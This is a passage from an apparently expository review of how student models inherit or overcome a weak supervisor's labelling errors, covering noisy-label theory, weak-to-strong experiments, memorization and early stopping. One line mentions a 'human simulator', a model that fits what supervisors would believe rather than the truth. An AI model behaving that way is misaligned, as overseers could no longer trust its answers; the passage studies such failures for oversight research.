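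People also seem to rely on assumptions about which goals and mistakes are likely. In experiments reported in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), people could still infer what someone was trying to do after watching them make mistakes. A model that allowed for mistaken goals, plans and actions matched their inferences better than the alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to people too, and they conclude that people must share such assumptions. A language model could plausibly learn many of them from human writing.

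This reply assumes that the prior is right about this particular supervisor. If the exam board did want to reward long attempts, the same prior would lead the student to "correct" marks that were already right, and the labels would not reveal the problem. The reply also assumes that the supervisor's mistakes are of a familiar kind. The 2021 experiments covered only three kinds, and it is not yet known which others people recognise.

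Li and Cai's example shows roughly how accurate a prior has to be. If the student's best guess is the target in world B, where v has a weight of −1, training on supervisor 1 is sure to reduce the error as long as the true weight is within 1.5 of that guess. A rough prior can be good enough for this decision, but someone has to know that the guess is that close. In world A, it would be off by 2.

### Several supervisors with independent mistakes

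Another reply is to use more than one supervisor. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why this usually takes at least three observers by counting the unknowns and the data. For yes-or-no labels, the unknowns are the share of items that are truly positive and each observer's two error rates, one for positive items and one for negative items. The data are how often each combination of labels occurs.

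| Observers | Unknowns | Independent quantities in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Liu illustrates the problem with two equally reliable graders. Each passes about 62% of answers, and both pass the same answer about 46% of the time. These rates would result if 70% of the answers deserve to pass and each grader misjudges 20% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. Nearly the same rates would result if 80% deserve to pass and each grader fails 24.2% of the good answers and passes 7% of the bad ones, and small adjustments to these numbers would make the match exact.

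With three or more observers, Dawid and Skene's procedure starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority verdict. It uses that guess to estimate each observer's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Walter and Irwig did this for three radiologists who had examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. They estimated that 5.4% of the men had this thickening, and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of these cases.

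The radiologist who appeared to miss 36% also had the highest rate of false alarms. Walter and Irwig noted that he might have been using different diagnostic criteria, or that the other two might have been making the same mistakes, so they did not conclude that he was the least accurate. The method assumes that all the observers have the same target and that, once the true answer is fixed, one observer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. It must also assume that the observers are mostly right, because the same labels would also fit the opposite answers if the observers were mostly wrong.

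More observers may be necessary when there are more than two possible answers. In *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) put the minimum at 2C − 1 labels per item for C categories, which is three for yes-or-no labels but 1,999 for 1,000 categories. Liu proves that three are enough for any number of categories if the labels are also "informative", meaning that no category's pattern of labels is a weighted combination of the others'.

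Since most datasets have one label per item, Nguyen and colleagues generate extra labels from those of similar items. Liu discusses a related method that treats the labels of an item's two nearest neighbours as extra labels for that item. This requires all three items to have the same true label. An earlier study found that more than 99% of items met this condition when the measure of similarity came from a model trained on clean labels, but only around 80% did when it came from one trained on noisy labels. However, borrowing labels doesn't make a systematic error independent, because a long wrong answer's neighbours may also be long and wrong, and the same grader will have passed them all.

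Language models' errors are also rarely independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

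Shared errors make observers look more accurate than they are, because the method treats their agreement as evidence that they are right. An observer who doesn't share the others' mistake may then look less accurate than they do. With four or more observers, the data can be used to test whether the errors are independent, but Walter and Irwig warn that the test may miss a problem. The labels can't reveal the part of the error that all the supervisors share because, as Li and Cai point out, adding any amount to the target and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves the labels unchanged. If every available grader favours long answers, adding more of these graders won't reveal the bias.

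### How far clean labels go

The most practical reply is that a modest number of clean labels will usually be enough, so nobody needs to solve the general problem. If someone carefully rechecks 50 long answers that the grader passed and finds that half contain wrong chemistry, that is very strong evidence that the grader is biased towards length. This reply doesn't require independent supervisors or a student with the right prior.

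The clean labels do have to cover the kinds of item the supervisor gets wrong. Li and Cai show that randomly chosen labels can miss rare cases. If the grader misjudges a type of answer that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the total, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none. A targeted search would find them faster, but whoever runs it must already suspect where the grader goes wrong.

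Somebody must also be able to produce the clean labels. A more careful chemist can recheck an exam answer, but nobody can do the same for a question beyond every available expert. Correct labels on easier questions aren't enough by themselves, because a human simulator like the one in the SmartVault would fit them too.

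## Which labelling errors a student absorbs

Suppose two graders each give the wrong mark to 8% of the answers in a chemistry exam. Grader C makes mistakes at random. Grader D passes 80% of the long wrong answers, which make up 10% of the exam, and marks everything else correctly. If a student model learns to give the most common mark for each kind of answer, it will make almost no mistakes after training on C's marks. After training on D's marks, it will pass every long wrong answer, including the kind D failed one time in five, so it will be wrong on 10% of the exam compared with D's 8%.

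A supervisor's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many errors its student will absorb. In a similar example from Li and Cai, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other, because the student can represent the largest error in only one of them. The results for C and D differ because only D's errors follow a pattern.

### Random, class-dependent and systematic errors

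Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, sort labelling errors by what the chance of an error depends on:

| Kind of error | Their name for it | The chance of an error depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Noisy completely at random | Nothing | A grader sometimes hits the wrong key |
| Class-dependent | Noisy at random | The correct label | A lenient grader passes 40% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones |
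| Systematic | Noisy not at random | The item's content, and usually the correct label too | Grader D passes long wrong answers |

Class-dependent errors are common in medicine. A study might confirm a disease in patients with a biopsy but check the healthy comparison group with a cheaper, less reliable test, so more of the healthy people get the wrong label. A labelling matrix describes such errors as a table of probabilities, with a row for each correct label and a column for each label the supervisor might give. For the lenient grader, the row for good answers is 0.9 pass and 0.1 fail, and the row for bad answers is 0.4 pass and 0.6 fail. Grader D's errors also depend on length, so no such matrix fully describes them.

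Most of the research that Frénay and Verleysen surveyed assumed that errors don't depend on an item's content. They consider this assumption unrealistic in many cases. People are more likely to mislabel an item that resembles another class or that is unlike anything they have seen before. The survey lists four sources of error, of which only slips in recording, such as an accidental click, are clearly random. The other three are too little information, mistakes of judgment, and categories on which experts disagree.

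### Why random errors wash out

Answers that look alike to a student don't always deserve the same mark. Let p be the share of some kind of answer that deserves a pass, and suppose the grader flips each mark with probability r. The student then sees a pass if the answer deserves one and the grader doesn't flip it, or if the answer deserves a fail and the grader does. The share of passes it sees is

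p′ = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = (1 − 2r)p + r

If p is 0.8 and r is 0.3, p′ is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.62. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½)

As long as r is below one half, 1 − 2r is positive, so p′ is on the same side of one half as p. A student that always gives the more common mark therefore gives the same marks as it would have without the errors, but its confidence in a pass falls from 80% to 62%.

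The errors also slow learning. In this example, they reduce the margin over one half from 0.3 to 0.12. For the expected share of passes to be two standard errors above one half, the student needs about 7 answers of this kind with correct marks, but about 65 with the flipped marks.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested how well language models cope in practice. The experimenters flipped the labels on some of the reviews in a training set, finetuned three models to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and measured their accuracy:

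| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Llama-2 did better at 30% than with correct labels, which suggests that these figures vary quite a bit from run to run. Even so, the losses were small at 20% and large at 40%. Llama-2 still reached 85% accuracy from labels only 60% correct, but Qwen2 was slightly less accurate than its labels. The mathematics assumes that the student pools the labels of many similar items. A model with many adjustable weights can also fit each label separately, and then the errors don't cancel out.

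### Errors that depend on the correct answer

The lenient grader fails a = 10% of good answers and passes b = 40% of bad ones. The share of passes the student sees is now p′ = (1 − a − b)p + b. As Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show, this has the effect of moving the student's pass mark. Instead of passing an answer when p is above one half, the student passes it when p is above

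(½ − b) / (1 − a − b)

For this grader the threshold is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If 30% of answers of some kind deserve a pass (p = 0.3), the student sees 55% of them pass and learns to pass them all. When an answer is clearly good or clearly bad, p is close to 1 or 0 and the student gets it right, so the student copies the grader's leniency only on borderline answers. If the grader passed 60% of bad answers instead, the threshold would fall below zero and the student would pass everything.

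Natarajan and colleagues correct for this by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Let L(pass) be the student's ordinary loss on an answer if the correct mark is a pass, and L(fail) its loss if the correct mark is a fail. The corrected losses are

- when the grader's mark is a pass: [(1 − b)·L(pass) − a·L(fail)] / (1 − a − b)
- when the grader's mark is a fail: [(1 − a)·L(fail) − b·L(pass)] / (1 − a − b)

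With the lenient grader's rates, these are 1.2·L(pass) − 0.2·L(fail) and 1.8·L(fail) − 0.8·L(pass). A good answer gets a pass 90% of the time and a fail 10% of the time, so its average corrected loss is

0.9 × [1.2·L(pass) − 0.2·L(fail)] + 0.1 × [1.8·L(fail) − 0.8·L(pass)] = L(pass)

Likewise, the average for a bad answer is L(fail). The student therefore trains on the grader's marks but, on average, gets the same penalties as it would from correct marks. This works as long as a + b is below 1, so it would even correct the training of the student whose grader passes 60% of bad answers. As a + b gets closer to 1, the multipliers grow and the student needs more data.

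A simpler method weights the two marks differently. For the lenient grader, a mistake on an answer marked as a fail counts 0.65 and a mistake on an answer marked as a pass counts 0.35, because a fail from a lenient grader is more likely to be right. On an artificial dataset, Natarajan and colleagues' methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

Both methods need an error model, here the rates a and b. The theory assumes these rates are known, although in the experiments Natarajan and colleagues tried several settings and chose among them using held-out data. The methods also assume the same two rates apply to every item, so they don't help with grader D. Suppose half of the exam answers are wrong. D passes 16% of these and fails no good answers, so the weights are 0.42 for a pass and 0.58 for a fail. D passes 80% of the long wrong answers and fails the other 20%. After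 weighting, the passes still outweigh the fails by about 0.34 to 0.12, so the student still learns to pass these answers.

### Why systematic errors survive

If the student is trained on one of D's marks for a long wrong answer, there is an 80% chance that the mark is a pass. With three marks, there is a 90% chance that most of them are passes, and with eleven the chance is 99%. More data therefore makes the student more certain of the wrong mark. If D instead marked 80% of long wrong answers correctly, the majority would be right with these same probabilities, because pooling labels strengthens whichever mark the supervisor usually gives.

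A student may not absorb an error even when the error depends on an item's content. If a grader finds questions about equilibrium confusing and marks them wrongly 40% of the time, most of the marks on each kind of answer will still be right. A student that learns the most common mark will absorb an error only if the supervisor is wrong more than half the time on some kind of item and the student can tell that kind from the rest. The misfit results covered the second condition.

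The first condition also depends on how many people label the data. If ten graders share the exam equally and only one passes every long wrong answer, about 10% of the marks on these answers will be wrong, and the other graders' marks will outweigh them. The habit then acts almost like random noise, although a student would copy it from a single grader.

### Testing errors of equal number

Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of error matters by giving students labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different items. They began with a simple setting that guaranteed the student could reproduce its supervisor's errors. They ran a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family on a dataset of science questions, recorded its activations, and trained a series of linear probes, each on the first k activations. A probe with a larger k can copy one with a smaller k exactly by giving the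 extra activations a weight of zero.

The supervisors were probes with a small k, trained on 10,000 correct labels, and they labelled another 13,000 questions for students with a larger k. The researchers compared three kinds of labels:

- With the supervisor's own labels, students hardly improved on their supervisors. They agreed with them on many more test items than the supervisors got right, which means that they shared many of the errors. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.
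- With correct labels that the researchers had flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's, students were much more accurate than their labels.
- With a mixture, made by taking the labels of the probe with k = 300 and adding various amounts of random flipping, a student that used all the activations recovered roughly the accuracy of the k = 300 probe.

When the labels mixed both kinds of error, the same student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as one would expect if students copy the errors they can represent. The results are also evidence against a strong form of the pointing view. The students had the same activations in all three cases, so how well those activations represent the correct answers can't explain why students did so much better with random errors. But a probe starts with no preference for the correct answers, whereas a finetuned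 language model may have one from pretraining, so this part of the test may exaggerate how readily language models copy errors.

The researchers therefore also compared six sets of labels on ordinary language datasets. One set came from a weak supervisor in the usual way. For each of the others, they started from correct labels and flipped enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. They flipped

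- labels chosen at random
- the labels on the longest prompts
- the labels on the shortest prompts
- the labels on items where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the labels on items where the strong ceiling model was most confident and correct.

Results varied widely between these six sets, although all had the same error rate. Random errors did little harm, and agreement with the supervisor's labels showed that students weren't learning the errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them quickly, faster than they learned the errors of a real weak supervisor.

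Flipping the labels on the longest prompts differs slightly from grader D's bias because it also marks correct long answers wrong. A student trained on the flipped labels has to learn to reverse its judgment once a prompt passes a certain length, while D's student only has to learn that long answers pass, which is probably easier. Since students could learn the reversed rule, knowing the subject is unlikely to protect them from D's bias.

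In the most extreme test, the prompt included the supervisor's answer, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Burns and colleagues also ran this test with the auxiliary confidence loss, which had an average PGR of about 0.8 on the original prompts. With the supervisor's answer in the prompt, the average fell to 0.046, although the method still helped noticeably on several tasks. A student that has already learned to repeat the supervisor's answer will be confident in it, so rewarding confidence can reinforce the copying.

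Burns and colleagues conjecture that if two students are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating labels will learn less well from a flawed supervisor. Their tests support the copying view for errors that are easy to predict and the more optimistic views for errors that aren't. They also added random noise to weak supervisors' labels to make them harder to imitate. The students did imitate the supervisor less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. One possible reason is that random flips can leave the majority label unchanged. If D flipped 20% of all marks at random, the share of passes among long wrong answers would fall from 80% to 68%.

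### Errors that people really make

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, compared human errors with synthetic ones on the same images. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the training images of two standard datasets of tiny photographs. Three people labelled each image in the ten-category dataset, and one person labelled each image in the 100-category dataset. They called the resulting dataset CIFAR-N. They then made synthetic labels that confused each pair of categories at the same rate as the human labels, so that trucks, for example, were labelled as cars equally often in both versions. The only difference was that the synthetic errors fell on random trucks, while the human errors fell on trucks that people had mistaken for cars.

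To confirm that human errors depend on the image, the researchers sorted each category's images into five groups of similar pictures. Human errors were more common in some groups than in others, and a difference this large would almost never occur by chance. Synthetic errors were about equally common in every group. The table shows an image classifier's accuracy after ordinary training on each kind of label.

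| Labels | Share that are wrong | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories, majority of three people | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| 10 categories, one person | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| 10 categories, a wrong label wherever anyone gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| 100 categories, one person | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

With correct labels, the same classifier reached 92.9% on ten categories. The 9% of synthetic errors therefore lowered its accuracy by less than one point, while the same number of human errors lowered it by about five. The third row doesn't represent any real supervisor, because the researchers needed the correct answers to pick out the wrong labels. On 100 categories, the gap between human and synthetic errors nearly disappeared, and several methods designed for noisy labels did slightly better with the human errors. Another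 method, ELR, did slightly better with human errors on all the ten-category sets but slightly worse on 100 categories.

Some of the human "errors" are also debatable. In several pictures of a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish" and the worker chose "man". The worker may have applied a different rule from the one behind the official labels. If so, a student that learned to answer "man" would have learned what this supervisor intended.

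Wei, Zhu and colleagues also found that classifiers memorized wrong labels more readily when they came from people. An image counted as memorized if the classifier gave one category a probability above 95%. This covers only the training images. A stricter definition by Feldman, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Memorization in deep learning*, helps to separate wrong labels learned one at a time from errors learned as a rule. For a training item x with label y, it is

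probability of answering y after training with this item − probability of answering y after training without it

A random slip on a short answer might score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because nothing else in the data suggests the wrong mark. A pass for one of D's long wrong answers might score only 0.95 − 0.9 = 0.05, because the student would have learned to pass it from the other long answers. A wrong label with a low score is more worrying than one with a high score, because the student has learned the error as a rule. The test accuracies in CIFAR-N are better evidence of this than the memorization result, because they come from new images.

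### Human errors and language models

*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) is the closest match to CIFAR-N for language models. The task is to find names in news articles and classify them as people, places, organizations or other. The benchmark has six versions of the same 5,885 training sentences, with labelling errors from experts, crowd workers, automatic rules and GPT-3.5, among others. For each version, the researchers made a synthetic counterpart that confused the same categories about as often as the original did. They finetuned a language model, XLM-RoBERTa, on every version and scored it against correct labels with F1, which penalizes both missed and false names and has a maximum of 100.

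| Source of the errors | F1 with real errors | F1 with synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Crowd workers | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| Automatic rules | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 68.6 |
| Average of all six | 74.4 | 76.9 |

With correct labels, the model scored 94.0. The synthetic versions had slightly more errors than the real ones, so the average gap of 2.5 points probably understates the difference. The gap was largest for GPT-3.5's errors and reversed for those from the automatic rules.

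Merdjanovska and colleagues also looked at names that had a wrong label in training and appeared again in the test. The model mostly labelled these names correctly when the errors were synthetic and fairly rare, but did badly on them when the errors were real. This is direct evidence that the model carried human errors over to new sentences, but because the names were the same, it may have learned the wrong labels for particular names without learning a broader pattern of errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a similar 2022 finding by Zhu and colleagues that BERT, an older language model, coped well with synthetic label noise but much less well with realistic errors that depended on the text.

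Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) had people supervise a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. Workers wrote replies to 1,000 instructions, spending only one or two minutes on each, and the researchers finetuned the model on these replies. They expected the workers' errors to be systematic, because they would come from faulty reasoning and social biases. Workers then compared the human replies with ones from models that hadn't been trained on those instructions, and in over 20% of cases chose the model's reply with at least moderate confidence. For example, one person had explained a random forest as an unmapped forest in nature, and a worker chose the model's reply, which correctly described a machine-learning method.

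So this student didn't copy all of its supervisors' errors. The mistake about the forest was probably easy to avoid, because the model already knew the term and few other replies would have contained anything similar. The comparison doesn't show how many errors the student inherited, since a reply can repeat one mistake, fix another and still be the better of the two. In parallel experiments with small models as supervisors, Ye and colleagues could compare students with a ceiling model. The students beat their supervisors but remained far below that ceiling, a gap the researchers attribute to imitated errors.

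### Where human errors on hard tasks would fall

These experiments cover tasks that people can do well, such as recognizing a truck or a name. Ye and colleagues point out that people who are short of time may not make the same errors as people who find a task too difficult. Burns and colleagues make a similar point about using small models as stand-ins for people.

Errors on hard tasks could be closer to random or closer to systematic. If experts can't follow a long proof and guess whether it is valid, their errors will be close to random, and a student could average them out provided the experts are right slightly more often than not. If they accept invalid proofs because the proofs are well written, they may be wrong most of the time on those proofs. A language model can easily tell whether a proof is well written, so it could learn this error as readily as D's bias towards length.

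*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) adapts a statistical model from the social sciences to split labelling errors into those caused by ambiguous items, by the lasting tendencies of individual annotators, and by unstable factors within a person. It applies the model to judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. A student should be able to average out errors from the unstable factors, and also those from individual tendencies if enough annotators don't share them. But detecting a mistake that every annotator makes requires correct labels, which are scarce on hard tasks, so nobody can yet say how much human error is of the kind that students copy.

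## Whether more training and larger models increase copying

How much a student copies may also depend on its size and how long it trains. Burns and colleagues expect a student with unlimited data to imitate its supervisor perfectly, yet most of the students they trained did better than their supervisors. Both could be true if students first learn what the supervisor meant and later learn its errors. In that case, their students may have done well only because training stopped before they learned the errors.

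### Correct answers first, wrong labels later

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ChronoSelect*, trace it to two findings from 2017. Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary neural networks can memorize a whole dataset even if its labels are random. Arpit and colleagues then found that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many images, and fit wrong labels only later. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, saw both stages in a classifier trained on tiny photographs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, it gave the correct answer even for many of the mislabelled photographs, but it later switched to the wrong labels. Newer methods for images, including ChronoSelect, still rely on these findings.

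*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports when small networks memorize wrong labels. With 40% of the labels corrupted, the networks predicted the correct label for 95.7% of the mislabelled items after five epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy on new items peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorization began around epochs 10 to 12, and after 200 epochs the networks had memorized at least 96% of the wrong labels.

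Liu and colleagues explain this order with a very simple student. The items form two clusters, and the student learns a weight for each of many features. At each training step, every item pushes the weights towards its own label, more strongly the further the student's prediction is from that label. Suppose 80 of 100 items are labelled correctly and 20 wrongly. An untrained student gives each label a probability of one half, so the correct labels push with a total strength of 80 × 0.5 = 40 and the wrong ones push back with 20 × 0.5 = 10, which moves the student towards the correct rule.

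As the student improves, the correctly labelled items have less effect on its training and the mislabelled ones have more. When the student gives the correct answers a probability of 0.8, the two effects cancel out, because 80 × 0.2 and 20 × 0.8 are both 16. The rule that separates the clusters then can't reduce the loss any further, but each item also has some features that differ by chance, and the student can use these to fit the wrong labels one by one. Liu and colleagues prove that if the clusters are tight enough, the student first gets better at predicting the true labels of the mislabelled items and eventually memorizes every wrong label. The proof assumes nearly as many features as items, which means between 0.8 and 1 feature per item when 20% of the labels are wrong.

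Early in training, the student tends to learn patterns that many labels share, whether or not they are correct. The wrong labels in this example have less influence at first because they are scattered at random. But if a chemistry grader passes most long wrong answers, its errors form a consistent pattern, and a student could learn that bias as early as it learns the chemistry.

### Holding a student to its early answers

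Liu and colleagues used their analysis to design early-learning regularization, or ELR, one of the methods that Wei, Zhu and colleagues later tested on human labelling errors. It adds a term to the ordinary loss on each item:

λ × log(1 − overlap)

The overlap is the sum, across all possible answers, of the probability the student now gives each answer multiplied by the probability based on its own earlier outputs. The number λ sets the term's weight.

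Suppose the student's earlier outputs gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on a yes-or-no item with a wrong label. If the student still gives that answer 0.9, the overlap is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it switches to the wrong label and gives the correct answer 0.1, the overlap falls to 0.18. Switching lowers the ordinary loss by about 2.2 and raises the extra term by about 1.5λ, so switching increases the total loss once λ is above about 1.45. On correctly labelled items, the extra term keeps pushing the student towards the correct answer even after the ordinary loss has almost stopped doing so. In the experiment with 40% flipped labels, the classifier trained with ELR reached high accuracy on both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled photographs.

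ELR doesn't need correct labels, but it depends on the student's early answers being mostly right. If the student has learned to pass long wrong answers by then, its extra term helps preserve that bias.

Networks don't always learn the correct labels first, either. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic memorized the wrong labels before they had fitted the correct ones. The experiments used full-batch training, which calculates each adjustment to the network from the whole dataset, and the paper suggests that a wrong label can then influence the adjustment more than a correct one. A small image network trained in the same way also learned the wrong labels first.

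### Memorizing an error without spreading it

Even a student that has memorized every wrong label may not repeat the errors on new items. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models from scratch on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of which had random wrong answers. One was 3012 + 2473 = 7143, where the correct answer is 5485. By step 4,000, the model got the first digit right on nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong answers in the training data. By the end of training, it had memorized nearly all of them and was still almost perfect on new sums.

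The model also kept calculating the correct answers to the sums it had memorized wrongly. Halfway through its four layers, Du and colleagues could read the correct first digit from its activations about half the time, and the memorized digit only about 10% of the time. The later layers then replaced the correct answer with the memorized one. The calculation still worked, which helps explain why memorization did so little damage elsewhere. But the errors were rare and had no pattern the model could apply to new sums, and Du and colleagues expect performance on new items to collapse eventually as the share of wrong labels rises.

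Finetuned language models can go through similar stages. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* describes work by Tänzer and colleagues (2022), who finetuned the language model BERT to find names in text, using training data with some wrong labels. They identified three phases, which they called fitting, settling and memorization. The paper also cites Kim and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that measured models' shared errors. They found that wrong labels usually do less harm when only a small set of weights is trained than when the whole model is finetuned, and attributed this to a smaller capacity for memorizing.

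### The peak within a single pass

Some of the students that Burns and colleagues trained went through a similar rise and fall, but much faster. When student and supervisor were close in size, the student's accuracy usually rose throughout training. When they were far apart in size, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the student had seen all the data once.

Memorizing individual items probably doesn't explain a fall within the first pass, because the student has not yet seen any item twice. Burns and colleagues conclude that the student was learning the supervisor's errors in general, which is closer to what imitation means here than anything in the addition experiment. Some of the fall could also come from the student forgetting what it learned in pretraining. Their auxiliary confidence loss made the fall much smaller on language tasks and also reduced the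 student's agreement with the supervisor's mistakes, so copying probably accounts for at least part of the fall.

To measure how much the later training hurt performance, the researchers selected the moment in training when each student was most accurate on correct labels. PGR was higher then than at the end of training, by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. Measurement noise may have made these peak results look slightly better than they were.

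Stopping at the true peak isn't a usable method, because anyone with enough correct labels to find the peak could also train on them. Without correct labels, training can be stopped when the student best matches the supervisor's labels on held-out items, but a student that is picking up the supervisor's habits keeps improving by that measure. On language tasks, stopping this way recovered about 10 points less than stopping at the true peak.

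A small set of clean labels might not be enough to find the student's peak either. If the supervisor and the strong ceiling are 20 percentage points apart, a 15-point change in PGR is only a 3-point change in accuracy. With 100 clean labels, a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a decline of that size after the peak could go unnoticed. With 2,000, the standard error is about 1 point.

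*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, a student with plenty of labels that stops training early fits every correctly labelled training item and none of the mislabelled ones. When labels are scarce, stopping early isn't strictly necessary, but a student that fits all its labels may do well or badly on new items.

### More labels from the same supervisor

More training can also mean more labelled items instead of more passes through the same ones. The largest experiments on this come from distillation. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to match the predictions of teachers that were sometimes smaller than the students. Some students predicted text better than their teachers, but according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*,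 this advantage shrank towards zero once the teacher-labelled text passed a certain amount, even when the student was much larger than the teacher.

That supports the view that doing better than the supervisor is temporary. Busbridge and colleagues also fitted a formula in which an unlimited student with unlimited data ends up exactly as good as its teacher, but they assumed this result when they chose the formula rather than measured it. Their students learned only from the teacher's predictions. A pretrained student has other knowledge, which might delay or limit copying.

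### Why larger students agreed less

Burns and colleagues found that larger students, trained without early stopping, agreed with their supervisor less often on language tasks, especially on items the supervisor got wrong. This surprised them, since a larger student has more capacity to learn its supervisor's errors. PGR on these tasks also rose with the student's size, but on chess puzzles it fell as students grew if the supervisor stayed the same.

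One possible reason for lower agreement is that larger students have already learned more. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, took two image classifiers with the same architecture, one 95% accurate and the other 58%, and trained each on a single photograph of a deer labelled "cat". The less accurate network fit the wrong label after 2 steps, and the more accurate one took 99. Capacity can't explain the difference, since the architecture was the same. Prior learning seems to have made the more accurate network slower to fit the wrong label.

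But greater capacity may also increase copying. In the arithmetic experiments where wrong labels came first, larger networks memorized them faster. If greater size brings both more knowledge and faster memorization, the net effect could differ from task to task. In the experiments with flipped labels on reviews, the middle-sized model lost the most accuracy, but these experiments don't isolate the effect of size. The three models came from different families, and only GPT-2 had all its weights finetuned.

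### How agreement and PGR can point in different directions

Agreement and PGR also measure different things, so opposite trends needn't conflict. Suppose two students learn from the same supervisor, which gets 30 items wrong on a yes-or-no test. For simplicity, assume both students get all the other items right.

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's errors the student repeats | 18 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
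| Errors the same model makes when trained on correct labels | 12 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Inherited errors, at least | 6 | 12 |
| PGR | 12/18 = 0.67 | 15/27 = 0.56 |

The larger student shares fewer of the supervisor's errors than the smaller student does, but it learned twice as many from the supervisor's labels. With correct labels, the larger student would have avoided most of its shared errors, whereas the smaller student would still have made many of its own. Lower agreement with the supervisor's errors therefore doesn't prove that larger students copy less.

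PGR is more informative here. Under these assumptions, 1 − PGR is the share of avoidable errors that the student still makes, which is 6 of 18 for the smaller student and 12 of 27 for the larger one. On the language tasks, PGR rose with size, so larger students probably copied a smaller share of the errors they could have avoided. On chess, larger students still made a larger share of them, but not necessarily by copying, because a position has many possible moves and a student can miss the best one without choosing the supervisor's.

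In chess, the size of the gap between supervisor and student seems to have been part of the problem. Burns and colleagues also tried bridging it in steps. The supervisor labelled data for a slightly larger model, which labelled data for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. The procedure helped only a little on language tasks in early tests, and not at all on reward modelling.

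Theory allows for both trends. In the random-feature networks of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the effect of more labels depends on whether labels or the student's features are scarcer. If labels are scarcer, their scarcity filters out the supervisor's errors, so adding many more eventually removes the student's advantage, while adding features does no harm. If features are scarcer, the student must exceed a certain width to beat its supervisor, and more labels then help. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), the outcome depends on the source of the supervisor's error. If most of the error comes from chance variation in the supervisor's training data, a suitable student can always improve faster than the supervisor as resources grow. If most of it is a consistent bias, this happens only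 under further conditions. Neither theory has been tested against the chess and language results, so both remain possible explanations.

Experiments with students far larger than their supervisors would help most, but Goel et al. and EleutherAI used students at most about 16 times as large, a much narrower gap than the widest in the original study. Their experiments confirm that students often beat their supervisors, but they provide little evidence about whether copying would return with a much larger student.

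### When a grader gives scores instead of labels

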